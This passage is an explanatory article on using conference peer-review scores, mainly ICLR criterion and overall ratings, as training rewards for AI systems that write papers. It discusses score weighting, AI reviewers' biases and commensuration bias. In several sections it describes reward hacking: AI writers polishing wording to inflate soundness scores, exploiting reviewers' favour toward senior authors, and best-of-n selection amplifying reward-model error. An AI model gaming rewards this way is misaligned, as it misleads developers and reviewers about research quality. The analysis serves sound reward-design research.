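# Overall recommendations and criterion-level review scores as reward targets

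## Review forms, scores and rewards

In peer review, researchers assess a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. In machine learning, conferences do most of this work, and their reviewers return written comments and several numerical scores for each paper. Criterion scores rate individual aspects of the paper, such as its soundness, novelty, significance or clarity. The overall recommendation is a single rating of how strongly the conference should accept or reject the paper.

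Conferences collect review scores to help them choose papers. Developers of AI systems that propose ideas or write papers also use these scores. They need a measure of success to train a system or pick out its best work, and thousands of experts have already supplied one. Developers must choose which score to maximize, and the choice matters because running a missing control experiment and rewriting the introduction can both raise a paper's score.

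### The ICLR form

Much of the research on review scores uses data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ICLR as the only top conference that publishes the complete review record of every submission. The 2026 conference had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or just under four reviews per paper (ICLR, 2026). It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4%.

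On the 2026 form, a reviewer gives each paper three criterion scores and an overall rating. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026), a study of how reviewers get from the criterion scores to the overall rating, gives the scales. The table below adds a description of each criterion, based on the instructions for AI reviewers in *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), and the labels that Zhao and colleagues used for the six overall ratings when they had AI models act as reviewers.

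| Score | Values | What the reviewer rates | Quality it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 poor, 2 fair, 3 good, 4 excellent | Whether evidence adequately supports the central claims; whether the experimental setup and methodology are sound | Rigour |
| Presentation | 1 to 4, same labels | Writing style and clarity, figures and diagrams, placement relative to prior work | Clarity |
| Contribution | 1 to 4, same labels | Importance of the questions, originality of ideas or execution, value of the results to other researchers | Novelty and significance together |
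| Overall rating | 0 strong reject, 2 reject, 4 borderline reject, 6 weak accept, 8 accept, 10 strong accept | Whether the conference should take the paper | All of the above |

Novelty and significance therefore have no scores of their own at ICLR. A 3 for contribution may mean a clever answer to a small question or a predictable answer to a large one, and readers can't tell which from the number. The 2026 review form for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), had separate ratings for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and included a reminder that soundness is distinct from impact. ICLR's presentation score covers both clarity and how well authors place their work among earlier papers, so a clearly written paper can lose a point for overlooking a close predecessor.

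The overall scale has no 5, so a reviewer with mixed feelings must choose 4 or 6. Small score changes around that gap determine whether many papers are accepted. Kitch and Shah modelled ICLR 2026 as if it accepted the papers with the highest mean ratings, and estimated that changing one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level would flip the decision on about 30% of submissions. This is an approximation, because the actual decisions are made by area chairs, senior reviewers who weigh the reviews and the discussion.

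ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide lists four questions to answer before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. The guide gives no formula for combining the answers. Each reviewer privately combines several qualities into one judgement, a step researchers call commensuration. Differences in how reviewers do this cause a distortion called commensuration bias. Reviewers may also change their scores after the authors respond, so Zhao and colleagues used the final ratings after discussion, averaged over each paper's reviewers.

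### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. *REM-CTX* (2026) describes a typical setup for a model that writes reviews, in which the model generates groups of candidate reviews, a set of reward functions scores each candidate, and the algorithm adjusts the model to increase the expected reward.

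This kind of training requires scoring far more outputs than any conference could review, so developers use a substitute for human reviewers. One substitute is a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings. To build one from review data, a developer collects papers with their scores and trains a model to reproduce the scores. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a similar step, in which an AI reviewer earns more reward the closer its score is to the average of the human reviewers' scores. Other developers skip this training and instruct a general-purpose language model to act as a reviewer. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a 2026 survey, describes a pair of models in which one has learned to mimic human evaluation scores and supplies the reward for the other, which generates manuscripts.

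A developer can also optimise for review scores without training the writer. In best-of-n selection, a system produces n candidate papers or ideas, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Features that the reward model scores highly become more common in the work that people see, and more so as n grows.

An AI reviewer can look more accurate than it is. Li, Ma and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 papers, with all ratings converted to an older ICLR scale of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. GPT-5.2's ratings differed from the human ones by 1.14 points on average. Ratings from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, differed by only 1.03, although its reviews had far less substance. The researchers' explanation is that human scores cluster around 5 and 6, so a model can match the distribution without judging the papers well. The distribution they report supports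 this, since answering 6 for every paper would give an average error of about 0.97, lower than either model's. The best of the models trained on reviews reached 0.85. A small average error may mean only that a model has learned the usual score, but a writer trained on these scores learns from the differences between papers.

Zhao and colleagues gave five AI models the abstracts and introductions of 600 ICLR submissions, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.35. If a developer used such a model for best-of-16 selection, and the two ratings followed a joint normal distribution, the winner would score about 1.77 standard deviations above average on the AI rating but about 0.62 on the human one. Most of the apparent gain would come from selecting for errors in the AI rating. The correlation would probably be even lower among sixteen drafts by one system, because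 they resemble each other more than 600 submissions from across the whole range of scores.

Some of the error is also predictable. When Zhao and colleagues changed the description of a manuscript's author from a little-published researcher to a senior one with over 100,000 citations, four of the five models scored the same manuscript 0.2 to 0.6 points higher. A system in training can learn to exploit a pattern like this. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving what the designer wanted it to measure. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) gives a simple example from the training of AI reviewers, in which an agent rewarded for looking up evidence might keep looking things up indefinitely and never write its review.

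For a system that writes papers, the corresponding danger is text that scores higher although the research is no better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "reward hacking" in this sense in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They let language models alter a paper's wording, organization, emphasis, captions and tables, but told them to preserve its methods, experimental settings, reported values and findings. This gives a workable definition of polish as changes to wording, framing or layout that leave the methods, data and results as they were. Rigour work makes the claims better supported, for example by adding controls, correcting proofs or repeating runs.

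Li, Wang and colleagues grant that clarity and exposition legitimately matter, and a presentation score rewards them. Polish becomes a problem when it raises a score meant to measure something else, and even a careful reviewer can find it hard to separate the two. ICLR's guide includes a model review that recommends rejection for four reasons, the last of them that the paper is "imprecise and unpolished". The reviewer's examples of imprecision include unclear notation, a false statement about what a standard algorithm minimizes, and a claim that the results do not support. Tidying the notation would be polish, but correcting the false statement would be more than that if anything in the method depended on it. The unsupported claim is harder to classify. Changing a few words could soften it, which is polish by the definition above, but the paper's claims would then be better supported. So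 a higher soundness score after a rewrite does not prove reward hacking. It depends on whether the rewrite brought the claims closer to the evidence or only made the evidence sound stronger.

### Three possible targets

A little notation, adapted from Kitch and Shah, makes the developer's options easier to compare. Let x be the vector of criterion scores in one review, in the order soundness, presentation, contribution, so that x = (3, 2, 4) means good soundness, fair presentation and an excellent contribution. Let y be the same reviewer's overall recommendation. Let f be a mapping from x to y, meaning any rule that takes the criterion scores and returns an overall rating. At ICLR there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible values of x, so f amounts to a list of 64 numbers, which need not fall on the grid of 0, 2, 4 and so on. Kitch and Shah fit one such f to 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026. They require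 it to be monotone: if every entry of x is at least as high as the corresponding entry of x′, then f(x) ≥ f(x′). Their model of a single review is

y = f(x) + w,

where w is whatever moves this reviewer's rating away from the one that the community would usually give for the same x. It may be personal taste or the circumstances of the review. It may also be a good reason that none of the three criteria covers.

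The developer can reward y itself. Reviewers have already weighed the criteria, and the reward reflects everything that influenced them, including w. But if a system's papers climb from 4 to 6 during training, the developer cannot tell from y whether the experiments or the prose improved, because a review with x = (4, 2, 3) and another with x = (2, 4, 3) may both arrive at y = 6.

A reward on the separate entries of x keeps that information. The developer can see when presentation improves but soundness does not, and can give soundness more weight or require a minimum soundness score. But reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection both need a single number, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the entries (a scalarization), and there is no obviously correct one. *REM-CTX* uses equal weights for its own reward components and leaves other weightings to future work.

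The remaining option is to use f(x) as the reward. The developer obtains the criterion scores x from reviewers, or from a model that predicts reviewers' scores, and combines them with f. The weights come from the reviewers collectively and w is left out, which removes one person's quirks but also any sound judgement that the criteria miss. The developer can still check which criterion score changed. But if a point of presentation raises f as much as a point of soundness, training will favour whichever is easier to gain.

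Keeping the criterion scores x helps only if they measure different things, and they may not. A reviewer who likes a paper in general may mark it up on every criterion, a tendency called the halo effect. In the extreme case all three scores repeat one impression, and a reward on x becomes a reward on the overall recommendation y. Evidence that reviewers score soundness and presentation separately in ordinary submissions would not settle the matter, because few of those papers were written to raise one particular score. Two scores can differ across past reviews and still respond to the same trick. A developer needs to know whether the soundness score, or a model's prediction of it, stays the same when a system changes only the wording. If it does, rewarding soundness separately weakens the incentive to polish the writing and strengthens the incentive to do rigorous work. If better wording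 raises the score, the system can keep polishing, and the developer will record the result as better soundness.

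## How much each criterion counts in the overall score

ICLR gives reviewers no formula for combining the criteria, so researchers have to infer the weights from finished reviews. Their estimates differ most for soundness, which is almost unrelated to the overall recommendation in one dataset, while something very similar to it is among the strongest influences in another.

### Two conferences in 2017

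For *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) collected 275 reviews of 137 papers submitted to ACL 2017, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Reviewers scored seven criteria from 1 to 5 and gave an overall recommendation. The researchers computed Pearson's correlation between each criterion's score and the recommendation. This correlation is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

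| Criterion | Correlation with overall recommendation | Standard deviation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Appropriateness | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| Impact | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Meaningful comparison | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Originality | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Soundness/correctness | 0.01 | 0.91 |

Substance here means the amount of work in a paper, whatever its quality. Taken at face value, the table shows that reviewers liked clear papers with a lot of work in them, and that their recommendations were unrelated to whether they thought the work was correct.

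In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) analysed a much larger set from the same year, consisting of 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The review form asked for scores from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, quality of writing and technical quality. They fitted one monotone mapping from these five scores to the overall recommendation. They then held three criteria at a time at their most common values (for example, 6 for technical quality, 5 for significance and 7 for writing) and plotted how the fitted recommendation changed as the other two varied. Technical quality and significance had a strong, roughly linear influence. Writing and relevance made almost no difference except at the ends of the scale, where very bad writing hurt a paper and excellent writing helped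 it.

Chance doesn't explain the disagreement. If the 275 ACL reviews were an independent random sample, a measured correlation of 0.01 would be compatible with true values from about −0.11 to 0.13, while the range for substance would be about 0.51 to 0.66. Lack of variation doesn't explain it either. Had ACL reviewers given nearly every paper the same soundness score, the correlation would have been small for that reason alone, but soundness scores varied more than those for any other criterion. (Impact is a different matter. Its scores varied much less, so its low correlation may say little about how much reviewers cared.)

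The way papers entered the ACL sample is a better candidate explanation. PeerRead includes a paper only if its author and at least one reviewer agreed, and 88 of the 137 ACL papers (64%) had been accepted. The IJCAI data also depended on consent, but they cover 2,380 of 2,540 submissions, with an acceptance rate of 27%. When most weak papers are missing, a paper with poor soundness is probably in the sample because it was good in some other way, and this hides much of the effect of poor soundness on the overall score.

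The two methods also differ in that a correlation between two scores lets all the other criteria vary, whereas the IJCAI plots hold them fixed. If ambitious papers with a lot in them also attract more technical objections, soundness would tend to be low where substance is high, and the two effects on the recommendation would partly cancel. The ACL reviews show some sign of this. Reviewers who recommended a talk gave those papers an average of 3.91 for substance and 3.93 for soundness, while reviewers who recommended a poster gave 3.29 and 4.18. But if the recommendation were 0.7 × substance + 0.4 × soundness, with both in units of standard deviation, the two criteria would need a correlation of about −0.57 for soundness to be uncorrelated with the recommendation. So this is probably only part of the explanation.

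The review forms also differ, since IJCAI had no separate score for substance. Its reviewers may have counted the amount of evidence under technical quality. The clarity results are easier to reconcile. The mean clarity score at ACL was 3.9 out of 5, so many papers scored near the top of the scale, one of the ranges where IJCAI reviewers also rewarded good writing.

The IJCAI result deserves more weight than the ACL one because it draws on 33 times as many reviews, from nearly the whole conference, and separates the criteria from one another. The ACL figure of 0.01 comes from 137 volunteered papers, so it is weak evidence that reviewers ignore soundness.

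### Contribution's share at ICLR 2026

Kitch and Shah analysed a still larger dataset, 75,859 ICLR 2026 reviews, and measured how much each criterion counts by its Shapley value. In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the criteria, and the winnings are the accuracy with which they predict the overall rating.

The calculation starts with every possible set of criteria: none, soundness alone, soundness with presentation, and so on. For each set T, the researchers fit a function that predicts the rating from those criteria only, using one part of the reviews, and measure its mean squared error on the rest. They call the negative of that error v(T), so that a higher v means better prediction. The Shapley value of criterion i is the improvement that comes from adding i to a set, averaged over the sets that lack it:

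sᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T without criterion i, |T| is the number of criteria in T, and d is the total number, which is 3 at ICLR. The factorials give each order of adding the criteria an equal say. With S for soundness, P for presentation and C for contribution, the value for contribution works out as

s(C) = ⅓ [v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(S, C) − v(S)] + ⅙ [v(P, C) − v(P)] + ⅓ [v(S, P, C) − v(S, P)]

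The three Shapley values add up to the total gain in accuracy over always guessing the mean rating, so dividing each value by that total gives its share of the gain.

Contribution accounts for 47% of the predictive power. Soundness comes second, so it must account for more than a quarter, and presentation comes last. No criterion's share is close to zero, and the 2025 reviews gave similar results. Presentation's last place also fits the flat middle of the writing scale at IJCAI.

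The 47% is a share of what the three criteria together can predict, which is only part of the rating. On the ICLR 2025 reviews, which used a scale from 1 to 10, the fitted mapping predicted the rating with a root mean squared error of about 1.1 points. Part of that error comes from differences between individual reviewers.

A single share per criterion also doesn't show how the criteria work together. Kitch and Shah used the fitted mapping to calculate how much one more point on a criterion adds to the overall rating, given the scores for the other two. The extra point adds about 0.4 when the others are at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they are at 3 or 4. ICLR's rating levels are 2 points apart, so a reviewer cannot add 0.4. If every change were a move of one level, an average gain of 0.4 would mean that one reviewer in five moved up, and a gain of 1.2 that three in five did.

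No weighted sum can reproduce this, because in a weighted sum an extra point of soundness adds the same amount to the overall score in every paper. Kitch and Shah's fitting method has a setting that ranges from a strict weighted sum to any monotonic function of the criterion scores. They chose the least restrictive setting because it had the lowest error on reviews left out of the fit. The strict weighted sum had the highest error of the settings they tried.

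The weighted sum still predicts ratings almost as well as the flexible mapping. On the ICLR reviews from 2023, 2024 and 2025, the flexible mapping reduced prediction error by only 1.8%, 4.5% and 1.8%, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Most of the prediction error comes from scatter that no mapping can remove, so a mapping with the wrong shape can do nearly as well as one with the right shape. A developer who only wants to predict ratings could use fixed weights and lose little accuracy, but knowing which improvements will most increase a system's reward requires the right shape.

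The size of the interaction depends partly on the numbers ICLR attaches to its rating levels. The 2026 form spaces the levels evenly, but the middle two levels on the 2025 form were 5 and 6, only 1 point apart, and a different spacing can give a ratio other than 0.4 to 1.2. This limits what the interaction can show about how reviewers think, but it matters less for training a system whose reward is the number itself.

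### Why a regression coefficient is not a weight

Many studies of evaluators measure each criterion's importance by fitting a weighted sum with ordinary regression and treating the criterion with the largest coefficient as the one evaluators care about most. Kitch and Shah prove that this method can lead to the wrong conclusion about which criterion matters most, even when evaluators are perfectly consistent and there are only two yes-or-no criteria.

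Suppose that a paper is either sound or not and either novel or not, and that reviewers rate it 1 if it is both and 0 otherwise. The rule treats the two criteria identically. Now suppose the sample has 30 papers that are sound but not novel, 10 that are novel but not sound, and 10 that are both. Fitting

rating = a₁ × sound + a₂ × novel

by least squares gives a₁ = 1/7 ≈ 0.14 and a₂ = 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Novelty appears to be three times as important as soundness. The reason is that the sample has 30 papers whose zero ratings pull the soundness coefficient down, and only 10 that do the same to novelty. With equal numbers, the coefficients would have been equal.

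The regression can even reverse the order of the criteria. Suppose a paper that is only sound gets 0.25, a paper that is only novel gets 0, and a paper that is both gets 1, so soundness alone is worth more than novelty alone. If the sample contains no papers that are only novel, the regression fits the remaining papers perfectly with a₁ = 0.25 and a₂ = 0.75, and novelty appears to count for more.

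Kitch and Shah apply this to a 2023 study by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, in which evaluators rated designs for a robotic arm on feasibility and novelty. Lane and colleagues inferred from the coefficients that evaluators with expertise in one relevant field gave more weight to novelty than those with expertise in two. Kitch and Shah show that the opposite is possible, but not that it is true. On the full set of those ratings, their flexible mapping predicted no better than a weighted sum.

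Shapley shares do not assume a weighted sum, but they still depend on the mix of papers. In the example with 50 papers and a symmetrical rule, guessing the mean every time gives a squared error of 0.16. Knowing only whether a paper is novel reduces the error to 0.10, knowing only whether it is sound reduces it to 0.15, and knowing both reduces it to zero. The Shapley values are then 0.105 for novelty and 0.055 for soundness, or 66% and 34%. Novelty gets the larger share because it predicts the rating better in this sample, where sound papers are common and novel ones are rare. The same effect could partly explain contribution's 47% at ICLR, if many submissions there are competent and few are exciting. Correlation among the criteria also makes the shares harder to interpret, because the formula splits the credit for whatever two criteria both predict.

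### Prediction and cause

These studies compare reviews of different papers, and none of them changed a criterion score to see how the overall rating would change. A criterion can therefore predict the rating without having influenced it. For example, a reviewer may decide on a 6 while reading and then choose criterion scores to match. Soundness would then predict the rating very well, even though the reviewer never used it to reach the rating.

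The ICLR analysis uses the model y = f(x) + w, which assumes that the leftover term w is independent of the criterion scores x. That assumption fails if a reviewer's enthusiasm raises both the contribution score and the rating. The fitted mapping then overstates how much contribution affects the rating, and 0.4 and 1.2 would be too high as estimates of a better score's effect.

For reward design, the causal question is how changes to a paper affect its scores, because a developer's system changes the paper and can't directly control the scores. A new control experiment might raise soundness and also persuade the reviewer that the result is important, which would raise contribution. Only experiments on altered papers can answer this question, which is separate from how criterion scores map to the overall score.

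### AI reviewers' weights

A developer who replaces human reviewers with a language model also replaces the human mapping from criterion scores to overall ratings with the model's. Kitch and Shah compared the two on papers from ICLR 2024, using about 27,900 reviews each from humans, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They fitted a mapping to each group and computed two quantities in squared rating points. The scatter is the smallest mean squared error that any monotone mapping could achieve on a group's reviews, and it measures how consistently the group turned criterion scores into ratings. The distance is the average squared gap between a model's mapping and the human one, over the combinations of criterion scores that humans gave. The figures in brackets are square roots, in rating points.

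| Reviewers | Scatter around their own mapping | Distance from the human mapping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 (0.6 points) | 0.97 (1.0 points) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.14 (1.1 points) | 5.16 (2.3 points) |
| Humans | 1.25 (1.1 points) | none |

GPT-4o's scatter was about a quarter of the human figure. Llama's was almost as large as the human reviewers', although one would expect a single model to be more consistent than thousands of people with different tastes. For the same soundness, presentation and contribution scores, Llama's rating also typically differed from the human one by 2.3 points, which is most of the distance from 3 (reject) to 6 (marginally above the acceptance threshold) on that year's form.

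GPT-4o's distance of one point deserves as much attention, because GPT-4o was so consistent. Random scatter averages out over many papers, but a system in training can exploit a steady difference from human judgement because it is predictable. Kitch and Shah also found that humans' overall ratings rose in a nearly straight line as one criterion improved and the others stayed fixed. GPT-4o's ratings rose quickly and then levelled off when the other scores were 2, but rose faster and faster when they were 3. Kitch and Shah treat this difference as tentative because GPT-4o used only part of the criterion scale.

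Both models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, tested the newer GPT-5 alongside GPT-4o. They asked instead which of a model's scores help predict a paper's later success. GPT-4o refereed papers from the 2024 finance meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research. It scored originality, significance, correctness and exposition from 0 to 10 and the paper as a whole from 0 to 100. The researchers then checked which papers appeared in one of the top three finance journals within two years, adjusting for factors such as the authors' publication records.

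Papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher overall were 44% more likely to reach one of these journals, a gain of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. Correctness and exposition scores each predicted publication better than the overall score did, and originality and significance scores added no information. GPT-5's correctness score also predicted publication, but its originality and significance scores did not.

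Only about 18 of the 276 papers (6.5%) were published, so a modest signal in the originality scores could have gone unnoticed. Journal publication also differs from a reviewer's rating, and finance is a different field from ICLR's. Still, the result is a reason for caution about having an AI reviewer imitate ICLR's weights. Contribution accounts for nearly half of the predictive power in human ratings, and it covers originality and significance, on which the models' scores were uninformative in finance. A reward that copied the human weights could therefore give the most weight to the AI reviewer's least reliable score.

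An AI reviewer's instructions also affect how much each criterion counts in its overall score. In their experiments on rhetoric, Li and colleagues used a "standard" and a "strict" prompt with the same form and the same soundness, presentation and contribution scores, but different rules for turning the evidence into an overall rating. The person who writes the prompt therefore sets part of the weighting, and can change it without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues left the weighting to the model in their basic prompt. When they gave GPT-4o a published referee guide that stresses importance, its overall score stopped predicting publication, though its correctness score remained informative.

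### What the overall score pays for

Suppose a developer uses the overall rating as the reward, and the ICLR 2026 mapping describes the reviewers or a model that imitates them well. If the mapping is causal, the reward increases most when reviewers find a paper more original and important, and less, but still substantially, when they find it more sound.

How much an extra point of soundness raises the overall score depends heavily on the paper's other scores. Going by the average over criteria, the gain is about 1.2 for a paper with x = (2, 4, 4), meaning fair soundness and excellent presentation and contribution, but about 0.4 for a paper with x = (2, 2, 2). A system that writes weak papers would thus get little reward for better experiments until its papers already read well and looked important. The smaller gain would also be harder to detect. With the same scatter in the ratings, distinguishing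 a gain of 0.4 from noise takes about nine times as many reviews as distinguishing a gain of 1.2, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain.

Training also responds to how long each point takes to gain. Suppose a point of soundness adds 1.2 to the rating and takes ten days of new experiments, while a point of presentation adds 0.8 and takes one day of rewriting. (The times and the 0.8 are invented.) Rewriting then adds 0.8 a day and experiments add 0.12, so a system with limited time would rewrite first, even though presentation has the smallest share of predictive power. The shares don't measure time spent, because reviewers see only finished papers.

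Best-of-n selection can also change how much each criterion counts. The 47% for contribution comes from comparing submissions with different ideas and results. If a system produces sixteen drafts of one paper from the same idea and experiments, the contribution and the evidence are the same in every draft, and only the presentation differs. Picking the draft with the highest overall rating then selects for presentation, even if reviewers give it the least weight of the three criteria.

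## Commensuration bias and whether it can be avoided

Average weights describe how reviewers combine the criteria, but reviewers could share a weighting that serves science badly. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argued that they often do. Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, used a theorem about voting to argue that reviewers of grant proposals can hardly avoid some bias of this kind. Both arguments matter to a developer who uses the overall recommendation as the reward, because it reflects the reviewers' weighting.

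### Weights that work against science's goals

Journals and funding agencies expect commensuration from their reviewers, and Lee compares it to pricing dissimilar goods. It makes unlike things easy to compare, but somebody has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had noticed the same problem in choosing between scientific theories, where no single objective function determines how to trade off accuracy, scope and fruitfulness. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and ICLR both leave the weights to their reviewers, so reviewers with identical instructions can weigh the criteria differently.

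Some of this variation is personal taste, and some may be prejudice, as when a reviewer unknowingly weighs the same strengths differently for applicants of different races. Lee is mainly concerned that, even if every reviewer is impartial, their weights can add up to a pattern that hinders the goals of science. Calling a weighting biased in this sense requires a view of what those goals are and which weights would serve them.

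Her first case is journals, where she argues that reviewers and editors give too much weight to significance, narrowly understood as novelty and statistical significance, and so undervalue replications and null results. She cites a survey of 4,600 papers in which the share reporting statistically significant results ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. In another survey, 72% of social science editors considered new effects more important than successful replications. When null results are missing from the literature, researchers who pool the published studies overestimate the effects.

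Journals can only publish what authors send them, so these percentages alone don't show that reviewers weigh the criteria badly. Lee reports that null results go unpublished mainly because authors expect rejection and never submit them. If she is right, the weighting does most of its harm before review. Some authors also adopt questionable methods that make a significant but false result more likely. Training a system on the same scores would create the same incentive.

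In grant review, the complaint is the opposite. Funding agencies say they want to advance the frontiers of knowledge, but an analysis of 32,546 NIH applications from 2010 found that reviewers put far more weight on methods than on innovation. When the other criteria stayed the same, a one-point difference in the innovation score changed the overall impact score, NIH's overall recommendation, by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 6.7 points for approach, the criterion for methods.

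Lee remarks in a footnote that 6.7 points looks odd on a scale from 1 to 9. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* describes how NIH multiplies the reviewers' average by ten, so that final scores run from 10 to 90, which probably explains the figure. On the scale reviewers use, the two figures would be 0.14 and 0.67.

Innovative proposals also tend to lose points on approach. In a survey of 288 reviewers for an NIH award meant for pioneering work, reviewers associated the most innovative projects with methodological risk, such as unproven equipment. Program officers at the US National Science Foundation could fund such projects despite lower scores, but reported spending only 1 to 3% of their resources that way. Applicants who expect this treatment play down what is new in their proposals or don't submit them.

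The evidence that grant reviewers favour method is fairly strong, although the figures are regression coefficients and depend on the mix of applications. It is harder to tell whether they favour it too much. An ambitious project with an unworkable method produces nothing, so even an agency that wants discoveries has reason to weigh approach heavily. Lee says that innovation needs "sufficient weight" but does not estimate how much that is. Her two cases give no general reason to put more weight on soundness. On her account, journals give it too little, since a sound null result is hard to publish, while grant panels give method too much.

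Carole Lee's "Commensuration Bias in Peer Review" lists remedies without evaluating them. A journal or agency can tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, or keep only the criteria that serve its goals, as PLOS ONE and PeerJ did when they asked reviewers to judge technical soundness and ignore significance. Editors and program officers can have reviewers score each criterion separately, then reserve some places for submissions that excel on a criterion reviewers usually underweight. They can also use coarser scales, which produce more ties, and break those ties by a stated policy. Accepting more submissions may also help, since reviewers and officers at the Research Council of Norway considered novelty more when funding rates were higher. Institutions can also open separate channels, such as grants reserved for innovative research and repositories for unpublished data.

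### A theorem about voting applied to criteria

These remedies assume that institutions can reduce the bias. Heesen asks whether a reviewer could be free of it even in principle, and first distinguishes two forms. Proposal-independent commensuration bias means favouring one criterion whatever the proposals are like. To avoid specifying the right weights, he counts only the extreme case, in which a higher score on the favoured criterion always means a higher overall score and the other criteria can only break ties. Proposal-dependent commensuration bias occurs when two proposals receive identical criterion scores but different overall scores. This could happen because the reviewer is prejudiced, or because their score for one proposal depends on which others are in the pile.

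Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of many people into one ranking, as an election does. Heesen applies it to a single reviewer by treating each criterion as a voter and each proposal as a candidate. Soundness "votes" by ranking the proposals from most to least sound, novelty by ranking them from most to least novel, and the overall scores are the result of the election. A commensuration function is any rule that takes all the criterion scores for a set of proposals and returns their overall scores. He asks it to meet four conditions:

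- **Universal domain.** The rule returns overall scores for every possible combination of criterion scores.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one proposal scores higher than another on every criterion, it also scores higher overall.
- **Non-dominance.** There is no criterion on which a higher score guarantees a higher overall score whatever the other scores are.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Which of two proposals ranks higher overall depends only on the criterion scores of those two.

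Violating non-dominance produces proposal-independent bias, while violating weak Pareto or independence produces proposal-dependent bias. The conditions include universal domain because a reviewer must be able to score any proposal.

He also assumes that the scores rank the proposals on each criterion, and that the size of a gap within one criterion may be meaningful, but that a point on one criterion has no fixed value in points on another. Under that assumption, no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more proposals. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the original theorem, about voters, in 1951, and Amartya Sen generalized it in 1970.

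An invented example shows how the usual rules fail. A reviewer scores three proposals from 1 to 10, with 10 the best.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Significance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 17 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Suppose the reviewer prefers whichever of two proposals scores higher on most criteria. A beats B on soundness and significance, B beats C on soundness and novelty, and C beats A on novelty and significance. The overall scores would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Majority rule therefore gives no overall ranking for this combination of criterion scores, so it fails universal domain.

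Adding the scores puts B first. If the form had asked for soundness out of 20 and the reviewer had doubled each soundness score, A would lead with 25 points to B's 23. If a point of soundness has no fixed worth in points of novelty, both forms record the same judgements, and a rule that uses only those judgements must rank the proposals the same way on both forms.

The reviewer could avoid the problem of units by ranking the proposals on each criterion and using only the ranks, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. All three proposals then tie on 6. If C's soundness score rises from 3 to 7, C passes B on that criterion and B falls to 5 points. A now outranks B although the scores of A and B have not changed, which violates independence. Ranking by soundness alone avoids all of these problems but ignores novelty and significance, so non-dominance fails.

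Independence is the condition that critics are most likely to reject, and Heesen gives a good reason to reject it. A reviewer with many strong proposals on antibiotics and only one on the genetics of heart disease might reasonably score the genetics proposal higher than she would have in a different pile. He replies that any legitimate reason like this belongs in the criterion scores, where uniqueness could be its own criterion or part of innovation. In his view, a reviewer who ranks two identically scored proposals differently without a reason is biased. In the earlier notation, he would move every good reason from the leftover term w into x.

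Adding reviewers does not solve the problem. NIH averages its reviewers' overall scores, and averaging can meet the conditions for combining different people's scores if an 8 from one reviewer means the same as an 8 from another. Instructions can help reviewers use the scale more consistently. But even if they all use it the same way, the impossibility result still applies when the criteria are not comparable with one another.

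Heesen limits his claim to grants. A funding agency scores proposals in a batch and often sets the cutoff later, once it knows its budget, so it needs a complete ranking. Its reviewers also have to weigh very different criteria against each other, such as a project's importance and a laboratory's suitability. Journals review papers as they arrive and are better described as accepting those above a threshold, so the framework would need adapting, though he expects similar problems. Like an agency, ICLR reviews submissions in a batch, but its reviewers rate each paper on a labelled scale and don't rank the full set.

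The reviewer could avoid this impossibility by refusing to score certain combinations, letting one criterion decide, or accepting a violation of weak Pareto or independence. She could also treat the criteria as comparable, in which case some rules, including weighted sums, meet all four conditions. Heesen doubts that reviewers would regard a point of significance and a point of approach as comparable.

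For a reward, comparability is the natural assumption to add. A fixed mapping f such as Kitch and Shah's always gives two papers with the same scores the same reward, and no third paper can change the order of any two. If f also rises whenever all the scores rise, and no criterion overrules the rest, it meets all four conditions, because it fixes how much a point on each criterion is worth in points on the others. ICLR helps a little by using the same four labels for each criterion, but "good" soundness and "good" presentation need not be equally valuable. The theorem therefore does not prevent a developer from building a consistent reward, but the developer or the reviewers still have to supply these relative values, because the rankings on the separate criteria don't contain them.

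### Racial disparities inside the criterion scores

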